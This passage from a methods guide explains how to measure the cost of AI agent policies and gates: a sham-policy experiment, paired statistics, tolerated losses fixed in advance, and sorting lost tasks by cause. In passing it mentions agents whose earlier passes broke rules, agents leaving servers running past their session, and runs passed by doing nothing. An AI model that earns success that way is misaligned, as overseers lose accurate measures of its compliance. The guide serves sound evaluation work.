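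*FIRE* provides the fullest test of a sham policy for agents. Its real policies are two rules that deny an action and a set of reminders that a program inserts when the agent reaches a state that preceded earlier failures. For example, one reminder appears when the agent is about to stop even though the server it started will shut down when its session ends. The sham policy interrupts at the same moments with text of similar length, but gives general advice to review the work. Two other conditions tell the agent to verify or reconsider its work on every task. The experiment ran GPT-5.6 Terra on 30 command-line tasks, twice per condition.

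| Condition | Passes on 14 covered tasks (28 runs) | Passes on 16 other tasks (32 runs) | Runs with the intended behaviour (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| Real policies | 17 | 21 | 22 |
| Sham policies | 10 | 19 | 13 |
| Always verify | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| Reconsider | 12 | 18 | 12 |

The sham interrupted 26 of the 28 runs on covered tasks, about as many as the real policies did, but produced no gain. The content of the reminders therefore seems to matter more than the interruption. The real policies never intervened on the other 16 tasks, and completion on those tasks barely changed. The instruction to verify everything may have led to four fewer passes on them, though that could be chance.

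The evidence is promising but limited. Real policies beat the sham by 25 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 46. The two researchers drew the tasks from the set they had used to develop the policies, and both co-founded the company whose software runs them. Provider rate limits spoiled many of the second runs, which the researchers replaced under a rule they had fixed in advance. However, 25 of the 30 second runs without a policy were originals, while every second run in the other conditions was a later replacement, so the comparison with no policy is partly between runs from different dates. The comparison with the sham is sounder because nearly all the second runs on both sides came from the same round of replacements.

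The experiment also had no sham refusals, which would be the most relevant sham for a gate. Where a real policy denied an action, the sham only gave advice, because repeated refusals without a reason could have trapped the agent. To measure the effect of a refusal itself, a team could refuse a randomly chosen permitted call once and accept the retry. An agent that often fails after this has trouble with refusals regardless of the rules.

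### How large a fall the runs can show

Running the same tasks under both policies keeps differences in difficulty out of the comparison. If the team runs each task only once per policy, McNemar's test uses just the tasks whose result changed, comparing the number lost with the number gained. For example, suppose 11 tasks change from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass. If the policy had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 5.7% of the time (p = 0.057), just above the usual 5% threshold.

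Pairing the tasks still narrows the interval considerably. In the opening example, treating the two scores as separate samples gave a 95% interval from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 5. With 11 tasks lost and 3 gained, the usual approximate interval for paired tasks runs from a fall of about 15 points to one of about 1. This interval excludes zero even though the p-value is above 5%, because the two methods use slightly different approximations. *FIRE* had the same mismatch in its main comparison, where the p-value was 0.061, and reported both results.

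Single runs can't show which of the 11 tasks the agent really lost. In *FIRE*, 16 to 19 of 87 tasks, depending on the model, passed in exactly one of two identical runs. At that rate, about 20 of 100 tasks would get a different result on a second run even if nothing had changed, which is more than the 14 in the example. The team therefore needs to run each task several times.

When each task has several runs under each policy, the team averages each task's results by policy, subtracts one average from the other, and then averages the differences over all tasks. It can get a 95% interval by resampling tasks. A program draws tasks at random from the list, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original list. It keeps all the runs of each drawn task together and recalculates the average difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *FIRE* and Yu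 and colleagues both used this method. If the team wants to draw conclusions about other tasks, treating every run as separate evidence would usually make the interval too narrow, because three runs of one task give less information than single runs of three tasks.

A small set of tasks limits what any method can show. In *FIRE*'s seven-task test of the policy on keeping services running, GPT-5.6 Sol's results changed on five tasks, all for the better. The p-value was still 0.063, because five fair coin tosses all land on the same side about 6% of the time.

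A team can estimate in advance how large a fall its test is likely to detect. The formula is:

**smallest detectable fall ≈ 2.8 × √[(2*v* ÷ *m* + *s*²) ÷ *n*]**

Here *n* is the number of tasks, and *m* is the number of runs per task under each policy. *v* is the chance variation within a task, calculated as the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the task's chance of success. *s* is the standard deviation of the policy's effect across tasks. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance threshold.

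Two identical runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *FIRE*'s disagreement rate of about one task in five gives *v* = 0.10. If the team cares only about the 90 tasks it tested, it can leave out *s*. With three runs per task, the result is then 2.8 × √(0.067 ÷ 90), or about 7.6 points. The spread between repetitions in Boundary-Bench implies somewhat less noise, which lowers the result to about 6 points.

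To generalise to new tasks of the same kind, the team has to include *s*. In Boundary-Bench, the differences between the foreclosed, affected and unaffected groups alone give a standard deviation of about 21 points. The table uses that value and assumes the 90 tasks are a random sample of the work.

| Runs per task under each policy | Smallest detectable fall on these 90 tasks | Smallest detectable fall for new tasks of the same kind |
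|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 points | 14.6 points |
| 3 | 7.6 points | 9.8 points |
| 10 | 4.2 points | 7.5 points |

With three runs per task, the airline team could probably detect an eight-point fall on its own tasks, but it might not have enough data to conclude that new tasks would show the same fall. To be more certain about which kinds of work the policy harms, the team would need to test more tasks, because extra runs of the same tasks reduce only the chance variation within each one.

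The combined part of the four-score comparison is harder to measure because it depends on four noisy scores instead of two. With 90 tasks and three runs, the smallest detectable value is about 10.8 points. Detecting a combined part of 3 points would take nearly 40 runs of every task in each of the four combinations. For most teams, an estimate that small is a reason to read the runs but is too uncertain to count as a finding.

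### A tolerated loss, fixed in advance

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the policy caused no loss. Yu and colleagues' retail test found no clear loss, but its interval extended to a loss of 7.9 points, so a loss of seven points would also fit the data.

Sankar and colleagues' results show how the word "significant" can mislead. Their gate lowered success by 1.8 points when it gave hints and by 3.8 when it gave bare refusals. Only the second fall was significant (p = 0.007, compared with 0.21 for the first), so the paper describes the version with hints as protecting the system without a significant change in success. But the two falls differ by only two points, and the version with hints may also lower success, even though the test was too small to establish that.

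It is better to decide before the test how large a loss the organisation will accept. If the airline team will tolerate a loss of 3 points, it accepts the policy only if the whole 95% interval lies above −3. The retail result would fail that standard because its interval extends to −7.9. It would also fail with a tolerance of 5 points but pass with one of 10, so the team has to choose the tolerance before it sees the scores.

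A strict tolerance requires a lot of data. If the policy causes no loss, showing that the loss is below 3 points on the same 90 tasks takes about 20 runs per task under each policy. Yu and colleagues had this problem when comparing their compiled rules with handwritten ones. With 50 tasks, their intervals extended roughly 5 points on either side, so they did not claim that the two sets were equally good or that either was better overall.

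The team should also decide in advance how to combine repeated runs and what to measure, which for a new policy should usually be compliant completions. On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues' gain was significant when two, three or four runs all had to succeed, but not when all five had to succeed or when the runs were simply averaged. A team that reports the most favourable of these five measures will too often report an effect that doesn't exist.

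Finally, the team needs a rule for runs that fail for outside reasons, such as a server fault. Davidovich and colleagues replaced runs spoiled by a malfunction, but never repeated a run once they had scored it. Without such a rule, someone may be tempted to repeat only the runs that look unfair to the new policy.

### Sorting the lost tasks

The four-score comparison shows how much the new policy reduces task completion, but not why. To find out, the team sorts the tasks that the old agent completes under the old policy but not under the new one.

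Suppose the team runs all 100 tasks five times under each policy and counts a task as completed if at least three runs pass. The old agent completes 70 tasks under the old policy and 62 under the new one, losing 11 and gaining 3. (This example is separate from the earlier one with 15 violating passes.) For each lost task, the team asks the following questions and stops at the first "yes", so it counts each task only once.

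| Question, in this order | Lost tasks | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the agent finish by a permitted route, only for the grader to reject the work? | 1 | Repair the grader and rescore every run |
| 2. Does the policy rule out every way of doing the task? | 4 | Reword the task, grant an exception or accept the loss, and credit a correct stop |
| 3. Did the gate stop the agent by refusing an action that the written policy permits? | 2 | Correct the rule |
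| 4. Did the old passes break a new rule? | 3 | Keep the policy, and help the agent find the permitted route |
| 5. Did the agent run out of time on permitted work? | 1 | Test a longer limit under both policies, or clearer refusals |

The order affects the counts. The grader comes first because, if the agent did the work properly, the policy has not hurt performance on that task. Foreclosed tasks have to come before old passes that broke a rule, because every old pass on a foreclosed task broke one. In the opposite order, the four foreclosed tasks would all be counted in the fourth row, and nobody would ask whether the organisation still wants that work done.

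False refusals also take precedence over old violations. For example, an agent might once have changed a booking without asking, but now it asks, gets a "yes" and is still refused. Although the old pass broke a rule, the gate needs repair because it now refuses a permitted change.

On the second question, the team should mark a task as unresolved if it can neither write a compliant reference solution nor name the restriction that rules the task out. Some tasks will fit none of the five rows, such as those where the agent had enough time but gave a wrong answer. The team should read those results more closely before blaming the agent or the policy.

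A cause inferred from the logs is only a hypothesis, because a run that contains a refusal may have failed anyway. The team can test the hypothesis by changing one thing and rerunning the task. If the team suspects a false refusal, it allows the refused action and leaves the rest of the policy in place. If it suspects the time limit, it extends the limit under both policies. If the task still fails in most runs, the team has not found the cause.

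In this example, the agent broke a new rule in all seven of the old passes in the second and fourth rows. If the other four lost tasks and the three gained ones involved no violations, and nothing changed on the remaining tasks, completions with violations fell by 7 and compliant completions fell by 1. Repairing the grader, correcting the gate's rule and allowing more time could recover up to four tasks, raising the score from 62% to as much as 66%.

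The three gained tasks also need to be sorted by cause. They may come from a harmful change that the gate blocked, from advice in the policy text, or from runs in which the agent passed by doing nothing. If the team looks only at the net fall of eight, it will miss three of the lost tasks.

The team can then repeat the procedure for the new agent, which lost 11 points to the policy, compared with 8 for the old one. To explain the extra 3 points, which come from the combination of the policy and the new agent, the team can look at the tasks that only the new agent loses. If most of them are timeouts, the new agent may need more time. If the gate is wrongly refusing actions that the old agent never proposed, the team should correct the gate before attributing the loss to the new model.
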